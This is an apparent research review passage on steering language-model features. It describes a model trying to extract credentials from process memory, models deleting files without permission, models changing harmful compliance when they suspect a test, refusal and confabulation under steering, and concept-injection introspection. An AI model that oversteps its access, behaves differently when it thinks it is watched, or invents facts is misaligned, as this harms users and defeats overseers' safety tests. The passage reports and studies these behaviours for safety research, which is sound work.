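In April 2026, Anthropic reported both effects in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. The researchers started from a session in which the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. The model searched the computer for them and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout the session and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

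The researchers had the model continue from this session many times at different steering strengths. Raising the feature made the model search for credentials much less often, often because it stopped, described the task as unsafe and declined to go on. Lowering the feature also reduced these searches, but in this case the model never considered searching the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. Measuring only the rate of credential searches would miss this difference.

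In some other settings, moderate steering made the model more likely to take the bad action, and only stronger steering made it mostly refuse. These refusals appeared at strengths well below those that made the text incoherent, so they were not a by-product of broken output.

Anthropic suggests that features of this kind represent the action itself, which makes it more salient and more likely, but also carry a negative connotation that can trigger refusal once it is strong enough. To support this, the researchers compared the feature with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the similarity of those three was only 0.13, barely above the 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues described as low. The change in behaviour across steering strengths is better evidence for the two effects than these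 similarities.

This account could also explain the buffer overflow in Claude 3 Sonnet, if the steering there made insecure code more likely but was too weak to cause a refusal. The two experiments do not settle this, because they used different models and tasks and measured steering strength in different units. One used multiples of the feature's maximum activation, and the other used a fraction of the average length of the activation vector.

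### Raising a sense of threat

The system card also reports steering with a paranoia direction, which is the closest of its emotion directions to a general sense of threat. Anthropic collected real coding sessions in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut each session off just before that action and let the model continue under steering.

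Steering towards paranoia or frustration made the model deliberate more often before acting and take fewer destructive actions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" had the opposite effects. Steering towards careful character traits, such as "cautious" and "perfectionist", had the same effects as paranoia.

Frustration and perfectionism had similar effects, so the result is weak evidence about threat in particular. A simpler explanation is that steering in any of these directions makes the model deliberate, and deliberating makes it notice the risk. Even without steering, deliberation lowered the chance of a destructive action. Each reported effect is also the difference between steering towards an emotion and steering away from it, so it does not isolate the effect of raising paranoia.

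Unsteered sessions showed the same pattern. The positive emotion directions were more active just before a destructive action than before a pause to think in otherwise similar sessions, and the negative and careful directions were less active. This makes it less likely that the steering result is only a product of unnatural activations.

### Raising the suspicion of a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. If this suspicion changes their behaviour, safety tests may misrepresent how they act in ordinary use. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tested this by raising and lowering suspicion in three open reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters each.

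The researchers first wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in how real they seemed. For example, one version might mention a plausible website and the other an address containing "mock". A language model then marked the passages where the tested models' reasoning referred to a possible test. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these passages from ordinary reasoning, then edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the direction the probe learned.

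The edits made the models mention a test more often. On held-out requests, the rate rose from 17.7% to 57.9% in QwQ-32B, from 22.9% to 44.7% in Qwen3-32B, and from 11.7% to 27.9% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

To measure behaviour, they used 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, that required the model to call a document-writing tool. Each task had one version that named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and one that named an invented institution, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

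| Model | Institution | Normal | Suspicion raised | Suspicion lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 69.7% | 85.2% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 37.5% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 20.8% | 40.2% | 15.4% |

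Raising suspicion made all three models more compliant, though only slightly in Qwen3. Their unsteered reasoning would suggest the opposite. In QwQ's unsteered answers to the paired requests, 16.4% of passages that mentioned a test came from answers that complied, compared with 38.8% of other passages. Abdelnabi and Salem think this is because the requests that did not arouse suspicion were less harmful.

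The edits also made the models more likely to describe the situation as hypothetical, with the rate in QwQ rising from 32.0% to 71.2%. This may explain the extra compliance, because a model has less reason to refuse if it treats a forgery as an exercise without consequences.

Qwen3's results are harder to explain because the model became more compliant whichever way the researchers steered it. They suggest that unspoken suspicion normally restrains the model, so removing it allows harmful behaviour. The edit may also have disrupted the model's safety training in some other way, and testing random edits of equal size would help to distinguish these explanations. The effects also depended on the task. When the models had to write harmful text instead of calling a tool, neither edit changed compliance significantly, although the researchers were unsure how reliably their automated judge recognised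 partial refusals.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified individual neurons in QwQ-32B whose activity differed between sentences that mention a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. Suppressing these neurons almost eliminated mentions of tests, while suppressing random neurons had little effect on them. Suppressing the identified neurons also made QwQ refuse less, whereas lowering suspicion in the earlier experiment had made it refuse more.

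Refusals fell even in answers where the model would not have mentioned a test, and Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing text about tests accounts for only 4–10% of the drop. The neurons themselves push the output towards refusal. One promotes words such as "test" and "testing", and another promotes "refuse" and "avoid". When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that points towards refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, while the model still rarely mentioned tests.

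These neurons therefore both detect tests and help produce refusals, which complicates every experiment that steers test suspicion. A change in behaviour may come from the suspicion or from a refusal signal included in the steering direction. Different methods can pick up different mixtures of the two, which is one way two experiments on the same model could reach opposite results.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) avoids this problem by editing the text instead of the activations. It removes a sentence about being tested from a model's reasoning and compares how the model continues with and without it. Among continuations that did not return to the subject, a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points. A sentence about a test of the model's abilities raised them by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The groups may have differed in other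 ways, because the comparison selects continuations by what the model wrote later. Still, the small effects fit the estimate from QwQ that the written suspicion itself has little effect.

Anthropic suppressed test suspicion in an early version of Claude Mythos Preview by weakening three related directions, for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The model mentioned tests less often, and misaligned behaviour in automated safety audits rose moderately. Cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model increased most, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. As a control, Anthropic also steered with directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, and these had modest or non-significant effects. General disturbance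 is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the control cannot rule out an overlap with refusal like the one found in QwQ. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing test suspicion sometimes increased misaligned responses.

Steering may also capture only part of what makes a model behave as if it were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a particular marker in response to signs of an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it was not brought the rate close to zero. Adding steering directions to the activations worked less well than these statements.

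## Steering experiments on features for unfamiliar names

Chat models also decline harmless questions when they lack the information to answer. A model asked for the birthplace of an obscure basketball player can either respond that it doesn't have the answer or make one up. Features that are active on unfamiliar names may help determine which it does. If so, artificially activating these features should make the model decline a question about a familiar person, and suppressing them when the name is unfamiliar should make it invent an answer.

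### Finding the features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the base model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

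They then recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown names is the difference between two shares:

score = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

The score for known names is the same difference reversed. To find features that work for names in general, they took each feature's lowest score across the four categories and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

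In Gemma-2-2B, the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the known-name feature was active on the correct versions. On songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-name feature was active for 53% of titles and the known-name feature for 6%. Because the unknown-name feature was inactive for almost half of these titles, its inactivity is weak evidence that the model knows a name. Ferrando's group also checked whether the features merely respond to improbable words, and found almost no correlation between their activity and how predictable each token was.

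### Refusals and inventions under steering

The features came from the base model, but the steering experiments used the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

Raising the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it refused only some of them. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Raising the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent an answer about a player who does not exist.

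In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the main experiment on 400 questions about unknown names. At the lower end of the original strength range, refusals rose from 33% to 79%.

The names in both experiments were unfamiliar, so the alarm was correct and steering only amplified it. The original evidence for false alarms, where steering triggers the alarm for a familiar name, is more limited. For Gemma-2-2B, it is one example in which the model declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ferrando's group tested a set of known names, and steering made the model refuse to answer questions about more of them.

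Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names can also make the model invent facts. Ferrando's group asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player the model did not know, at several steering strengths. Without steering, the model answered "Berlin, Germany". At strengths of 200 and 300, it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, still within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player. At 800, it also changed his surname to Barnhart. This is only one question, but an experiment that tested just one of these strengths could have recorded either a refusal or a confabulation.

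The unknown-name feature may cause refusals partly by blocking recall. In Gemma-2-2B, certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Raising the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was familiar. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, where steering had a weaker effect on refusals, the corresponding feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than a random feature did in only 1 of 10 comparisons.

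Raising the unknown-name feature also changed what the model reported about its own knowledge. When Ferrando's group asked the model whether it was sure it knew a familiar name, the intervention lowered the score of "Yes" relative to "No".

### False alarms at ordinary strengths

Adding a vector twice as long as the residual stream vector takes the model far outside what ordinary text produces. Che and Li therefore set the unknown-name feature to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its normal range. Doing this at the last token of the name changed the refusal rate on unknown names by 1.5 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Setting the feature at the same token to the value reached by the original steering raised the refusal rate by 12 points.

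A direct test of false alarms used 148 questions about known names, each paired with a similar question about an unknown name. The model declined the unknown-name questions 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from each unknown name to its known partner reproduced only 12% of this gap, or about 3 points, and the effect was again not distinguishable from zero.

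The known-name feature had just as little influence. The model answers more accurately when a question names the game "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it uses the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-name feature recovered none. The helpful information is present at that token, but this feature carries little of it.

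Che and Li repeated the copying test with the difference between average activations for known and unknown names at layer 15, and this direction had a larger effect. Copying the value along it reproduced 27% of the gap in refusals in Gemma-2-2B and 89%, or about 40 percentage points, in Llama 3.1 8B. A false alarm of ordinary strength at one token was therefore enough to make Llama decline many questions it would otherwise have answered.

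Suppressing the alarm feature gave the opposite pattern. Setting its activation on each unknown name to its value on the matched known name removed 61% of the gap in Gemma but only 7% in Llama. Other parts of Llama may carry the same information and sustain the refusal. A feature can therefore be enough to trigger a response without being necessary for it.

### "Can't answer" as the default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) proposes a circuit that could explain why activating an unfamiliar-name alarm feature sometimes has so little effect. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the model recognises a name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress them and the model answers. An unfamiliar name, such as the invented "Michael Batkin", leaves the "can't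 answer" features active. They are therefore gate features, which lead to a refusal unless something suppresses them.

When researchers activated the model's "known answer" features, or suppressed its "unknown name" or "can't answer" features, the model claimed fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The reverse intervention, activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Michael Jordan, was not enough to make the model refuse. The proposed circuit could explain this, because the features that recognise Jordan would still be suppressing "can't answer". When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features instead, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". These interventions needed strengths well above the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

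The same circuit can fail without any steering. The "known entity" features track whether the model recognises a name, not whether it knows the answer. If the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person, these features may still suppress the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that he did not write.

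It is unclear how widely this account applies. If familiarity switches off a default refusal, raising the known-name feature should sharply reduce refusals, but it reduced them only slightly in Gemma-2-2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Those experiments raised a single feature, which may be too small a part of the signal. Some models also have no default refusal. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested models from four families on Polish names. Probes could distinguish real from invented names in every family, but of the four models tested for refusals, only Google's Gemma-4-12B ever refused. The other three gave 1,600 answers each.

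### Perfect detection with little control

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues found a sharper separation between detecting an unfamiliar name and acting on it. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, which Ferrando's group had also steered. Their main set had 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones.

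The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt and measured them by area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen invented name above a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. From layer 5 onwards the AUC was 1.000, so every invented name scored above every real one. They tested each question with a probe trained on the others, so the probe had not memorised the answers.

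This task was easier than the one Ferrando's group set, because many of the invented names look invented. In Che and Li's retest, the unknown-name feature had an AUC of 0.745, but the names in that test were real and obscure. Here, the length of a name's input vector, before any layer had processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. Spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the output of one attention head also separated obscure real names from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993.

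Galeone and colleagues then tried to turn detection into refusal:

- One SAE feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of invented names and no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change refusals, and cost two correct answers about real things.
- Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated the two groups changed nothing.
- The difference between the average activations for invented and real names separated the groups perfectly. Adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and fabricate more.

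The mean difference promoted an incoherent mix of words. Galeone's group take this as a sign that it captured differences in prompt structure, which is a known weakness of this method.

A direction built from output words worked better. The model's final step uses one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and pushing the residual stream along a token's vector raises that token's score. Galeone's group averaged the vectors for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There", then subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". Adding the result in layers 20 to 25 reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40% on 100 invented names and caused no refusals on 50 real ones. This direction also separates invented from real names almost perfectly. But adding it directly raises the scores of words that begin cautious answers, so the result does not show that amplifying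 a feature that only detects unfamiliar names would reduce fabrication.

### The angle between detecting and refusing

To compare detection with control, Galeone's group built a refusal direction from output words too. It promotes "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" over "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Arditi and colleagues instead computed their refusal direction from activations on harmful requests.

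The word-based detecting direction and this refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12, so they are about 83° apart, nearly at right angles. This is a small but real alignment, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. The detecting direction taken from average activations had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, or an angle of about 93°.

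The cosine of 0.12 partly reflects the choice of words. "I" is on the promoted list for both directions and "The" is on the opposing list for both, which raises the cosine. "It" counts towards caution in one direction and against refusal in the other, which lowers it. Galeone's group found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families and took this consistency as evidence against an artefact. But they used the same word lists in every model, so the consistency cannot rule out an effect of the lists. The cosine of −0.06 partly avoids this problem, because only one of its two directions depends on chosen words.

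### The 15-degree rotation

If the detecting direction says too little about refusing, mixing in some of the refusal direction might help. Galeone's group rotated one towards the other:

d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_refuse⊥

d_refuse⊥ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detecting direction. At 15°, the mixture is 0.966 times the detecting direction plus 0.259 times d_refuse⊥, and it is still about 68° from the refusal direction.

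The researchers chose a 15° rotation after trying six angles on 20 invented and 20 real names. The model refused questions about 60% of the invented names without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the 15° rotation. The last two figures differ by a single question, and even rotating the direction by 90° produced an 80% refusal rate. The researchers accept that this test was too small to identify a best angle.

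They then tested the 15° direction on a separate and harder set of questions.

| Questions | Number | Without steering | With the 15° direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions, such as "the Treaty of Valmora" | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Well-known real facts | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
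| Real names that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Steering caused only one false refusal in 55 questions about real things. That is useful for reducing fabrication, but it does not show that the rotation helped, because Galeone's group did not test the unrotated direction on this set. The smaller test suggests the unrotated direction might have done nearly as well.

### Why the angle does not predict steering

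Galeone's group tried and rejected the interpretation that a high cosine, measured before steering, means a detector will also control the behaviour.

The experiments compared refusal with a behaviour that is easy to steer. When asked for data in JSON format, Gemma-2-2B normally wraps its answer in code-block markers. One word-based direction detects this habit and, when added, removes it every time. A second detector, built from activations, was nearly at a right angle to the direction that controls the habit, so a behaviour can be perfectly controllable even when the cosine similarity between a detector and the controlling direction is low.

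There is also no single direction for detecting invented names. The word-based and activation-based detectors both separate invented from real names almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them is only 0.11. The two behaviours differed in whether the direction that controls the response also detects the condition. The direction for code-block markers detected its condition with an AUC near 1, while the refusal direction separated invented from real names with an AUC of only about 0.7.

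Results from other models support the warning. Llama-3.2-1B has a cosine of 0.20, almost as low as Gemma's, but even without steering, it refuses every question about an invented name. Training Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions left its cosine at 0.12, but changed where real and invented names fall along the detecting direction.

Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction at layer 30 of Gemma-4-12B by subtracting the average activations for unfamiliar athletes from those for well-known ones. Steering away from familiarity raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward familiarity lowered refusals on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for all of them.

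The cosine between this direction and a refusal direction from a later layer was −0.14. When reversed to point towards unfamiliarity, the direction is therefore about 82° from the refusal direction. The angle was almost the same in Gemma-2-2B, where control largely failed. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two studies built their directions differently, but it suggests that the angle is of little use for predicting whether control will work.

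Brzezinka's experiment was limited because it covered only 42 athletes in each group and used the same names to compute and test the direction. Equally large pushes in random directions never caused a refusal, but at the strengths that gave the largest effects, they turned every answer into broken text. These results show that the size of a push alone does not produce refusals, but directions other than familiarity might still do so.

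### Why the results on Gemma-2-2B differ

Ferrando's group made Gemma-2-2B refuse by raising the activation of one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for unfamiliar names, while Galeone's group raised another such feature in the same model and saw no change.

| Experiment | Direction | Layer | Where added | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Unknown-name feature | 15 | Last token of the name and formatting tokens | About 2 times the residual stream's length | Almost all unknown names refused |
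| Che and Li | Same feature | 15 | Last token of the name | High natural value | Refusals up 1.5 points |
| Che and Li | Same feature | 15 | Last token of the name | Value reached by the original steering | Refusals up 12 points |
| Galeone and colleagues | Different SAE feature | 22 | During generation | Up to 50 times | No change in refusals |
| Galeone and colleagues | Word-based detecting direction | 20–25 | During generation | About 0.2 times the residual stream's length | Fabrication down from about 70% to about 40% |

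Both the strength and the position of the push affect how often the model refuses. When Che and Li pushed the same feature at the same token, refusals rose clearly only when the push took the feature outside its natural range. The same strong push raised refusals by 12 points when they applied it at the name alone and by 46 points when they applied it from the name to the end of the prompt, although the two tests used different questions. Position had a similar effect in their control experiment, which used a direction for refusing instructions. Removing that direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by about 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

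The layer could also matter. The attention heads that retrieve facts about a name are in layers 18 and 20. Steering at layer 15 can change what they read from the name, but steering at layer 22 cannot, because the heads have already run. If blocked recall is part of what causes refusals, steering the later feature could not cause them this way, even if the feature detects unfamiliar names perfectly well. Nobody has tested this explanation.

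Another difference is that Ferrando's group used the names of real but obscure players, films, cities and songs, while Galeone's group used invented names. The model may handle a name that rarely appears in its training data differently from the name of a country that doesn't exist.

Neither the model nor the method alone is likely to explain why the mean difference failed. Che and Li took a mean difference at the name in layer 15 of the same model, and it moved refusals in the expected direction. Brzezinka took activations from the last token of the prompt, as Galeone's group did, and gained almost complete control of a newer Gemma model. The layer, the questions and the steering strength remain possible causes.

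To separate these explanations, researchers would need to steer both SAE features on the same questions, at the same token positions and with pushes of equal length. They would also need to test both features on familiar names, since most of the refusals in these experiments were responses to questions the model had good reason to decline.

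## Injection experiments that ask the model what it notices

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred the effect of an intervention from what the model did next. They can also tell a model that they may be tampering with its activations and ask whether it notices anything, which tests for an alarm about the model's own processing. They add the direction for an arbitrary concept, such as bread, instead of raising an alarm feature directly, and check whether this leads the model to report something unusual.

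Researchers call this method concept injection. They ask the model whether it notices an injected concept. A "yes" is correct if they injected one, even if the model then names the wrong concept, and a false alarm if they didn't. "Notice" and "detect" here mean only that the model reports an injection when there is one, and do not imply awareness in the human sense.

### How Lindsey's experiment works

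Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025, so they describe models that the company has since replaced. The main experiment had five steps:

1. Make a vector for each concept. The model reads "Tell me about bread", and Lindsey records its activations at the last token before the answer. Subtracting the average for 100 other words leaves a vector for what is specific to bread. Lindsey made 50 such vectors.
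2. Explain the set-up to the model. The prompt comes from a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half of the trials. The model's reply is fixed as "Ok."
3. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if it does, what the thought concerns. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.
4. Repeat this at different layers and at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination. A strength of 2 adds twice the concept vector.
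5. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the answers. A success is a coherent answer that reports an injected thought, names the right concept or a close relative, and does not name it before reporting it.

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without injection, the production models never reported an injected thought.

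The samples are small. A rate of 20% in 50 trials is about 10 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The 20% is also the best result from a search over many settings, so it is biased somewhat upward.

In failed trials at low strengths, the model usually denied that there was an injection. Sometimes the concept affected the denial. With "ocean" injected, for example, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the concept dominated the response. With "dust" injected, the model described a speck of dust as if it were there, and stronger injections led to garbled text.

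Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", although it had some success with every category of concept Lindsey tried.

Random vectors had a weaker effect. Opus 4.1 reported an injection only when the vector was as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and did so in 9 of 100 trials. The words it named, which included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made up these answers, although it may still have detected the disturbance. The model also named unrelated words when given reversed concept vectors, but at strength 4 it detected them about as often as ordinary concept vectors.

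Post-training made a large difference to the results. Base models often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and none had more successes than false alarms. Some Claude versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also had high false alarm rates. In one of them, a version of Opus 4, the most common falsely reported thoughts were "apple" and "elephant".

### Why noticing must come before naming

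Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model has noticed the injection. Steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to say "bread", so it may give that answer when asked what it is thinking about without having noticed anything. After writing the word, the model can also infer from its own answer that something odd has happened.

In one of Lindsey's trials, the model denied that there was an injection, used the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, called this odd and then reported an injected thought. This counts as a failure because the model could have learned about the injection from its own text. If the model reports an injection before anything unusual appears in its answer, the information must have come from its activations.

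The rule is slightly looser in practice, because the grading instructions in the appendix to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* allow the model to name the concept at the same time as it reports noticing it. One accepted sample answer is "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the injected word. Steering alone could plausibly produce a sentence like that.

An urge to say "bread" could also lead the model to answer "yes" correctly if only a "yes" gave it a chance to talk about bread. To test this, Lindsey told the model to name any concept of its choice if it did not detect a thought. The model could then mention bread after either answer, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, which makes this explanation less likely.

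Even in a successful trial, the researcher can verify only the model's claims that there was an injection and what it was about, because the researcher knows only which vector was injected, where and how strongly. When "algorithms" was injected, Opus 4.1 compared the experience to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. Other answers described emotional reactions. The experiment doesn't show whether these descriptions correspond to anything in the model, and Lindsey warns that they may be confabulated. The prompt also encourages such descriptions by telling the model in advance that someone may put thoughts into its "mind".

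Without that explanation, the model did much worse. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered "yes" in 20% of trials without injection and 42% with it. Only 2 of the 50 answers with injection related to the concept in a way that suggested introspection. One described "architectural spaces" when the concept was "amphitheaters", and the other mentioned memory when the concept was "memories". The "yes" answers without injection show that the absence of false alarms in the main experiment depended on how Lindsey asked the question.

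### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's prompt with 821 concepts and ran about 88,000 injection trials. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

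Both models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama reported an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. "Dog" ranked high in both models. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess a default word.

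The wrong guesses alone are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the grader accepted any word related to the injected concept. A vague answer such as "weather" for "lightning" would count as correct, so only unrelated answers were marked wrong. But even with this generous grading, the models rarely named the concept, and three further experiments also separated detecting from naming.

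In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread." This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Qwen's correct naming at layer 35 rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The out-of-place word caused no false alarms when nothing was injected.

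Another experiment stopped steering Qwen as soon as it began to answer. Detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Information that something was wrong was therefore available before the answer began, but naming the concept depended partly on continued steering.

They also measured how far into the answer each guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and its correct ones after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. One would expect this if "apple" is the default guess and steering sometimes has enough time to replace it.

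In this account, the model names the concept correctly mostly because of ordinary steering. Once it has reported an injection and begun a sentence about the content, the added vector makes the right word more likely. Lindsey argues similarly that the initial "yes" is what needs explaining in the Claude results, because a steered model can be expected to talk about the concept afterwards.

### A signal that the final answer denies

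A model that answers "no" may still carry information about the injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers while it processed a short opening exchange, and removed the concept before asking the question. The only remaining trace was in the values the model had stored for the earlier tokens. The words of the exchange were fixed, so the model could not infer the injection from its own writing.

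The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next token instead of collecting written answers. By default, injection raised this probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added to the prompt a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this document, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

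The logit lens applies the model's final step, which converts activations into token scores, to the activations at an earlier layer. This gives a rough picture of what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. With this method, signs of the injection appeared from about layer 48. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% between layers 58 and 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

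Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more than they did in trials without an injection. A model can therefore rarely answer "yes" and still have a much stronger signal internally. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models not to make unusual claims about themselves, but they did not test this.

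The internal activations also carried information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a shuffled list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. They measured in bits how much its predictions revealed about the right answer. With nine equally likely concepts, guessing gives 0 bits and perfect identification gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The explanatory document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best prompt reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

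This measurement shows only that the injected concept still influences later activations, so it need not conflict with the finding that detection does not depend on content. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this influence can persist without being part of what triggers the report, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their best prompt for identifying concepts was also one where detection was no better than chance, which is further evidence that identification can succeed when detection fails.

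It is also unclear how much the accuracy of the document matters. The table shows each prompt's score, which is the average of the share of injections the model detected and the share of injection-free cases in which it correctly denied an injection. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | What the prompt asked about | Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | An injected thought | None | 50.1% |
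| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | An injected thought | Explanation of introspection | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Altered weights (false) | Explanation of introspection | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Whether a concept seems "salient" | None | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Whether a concept seems "salient" | Meaningless filler | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | An injected thought | Explanation of introspection | 88.6% |
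| Llama-3.3-70B | An injected thought | None | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | An injected thought | Explanation of introspection | 37.9% |

A false description of the intervention worked at least as well as the true one, and filler text worked as well as any explanation when the question was vague. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation made detection worse. The rise to 39.9% shows that prompts can bring out a hidden signal, but it doesn't show that accurate information generally does so.

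### Whether injection only pushes models towards "yes"

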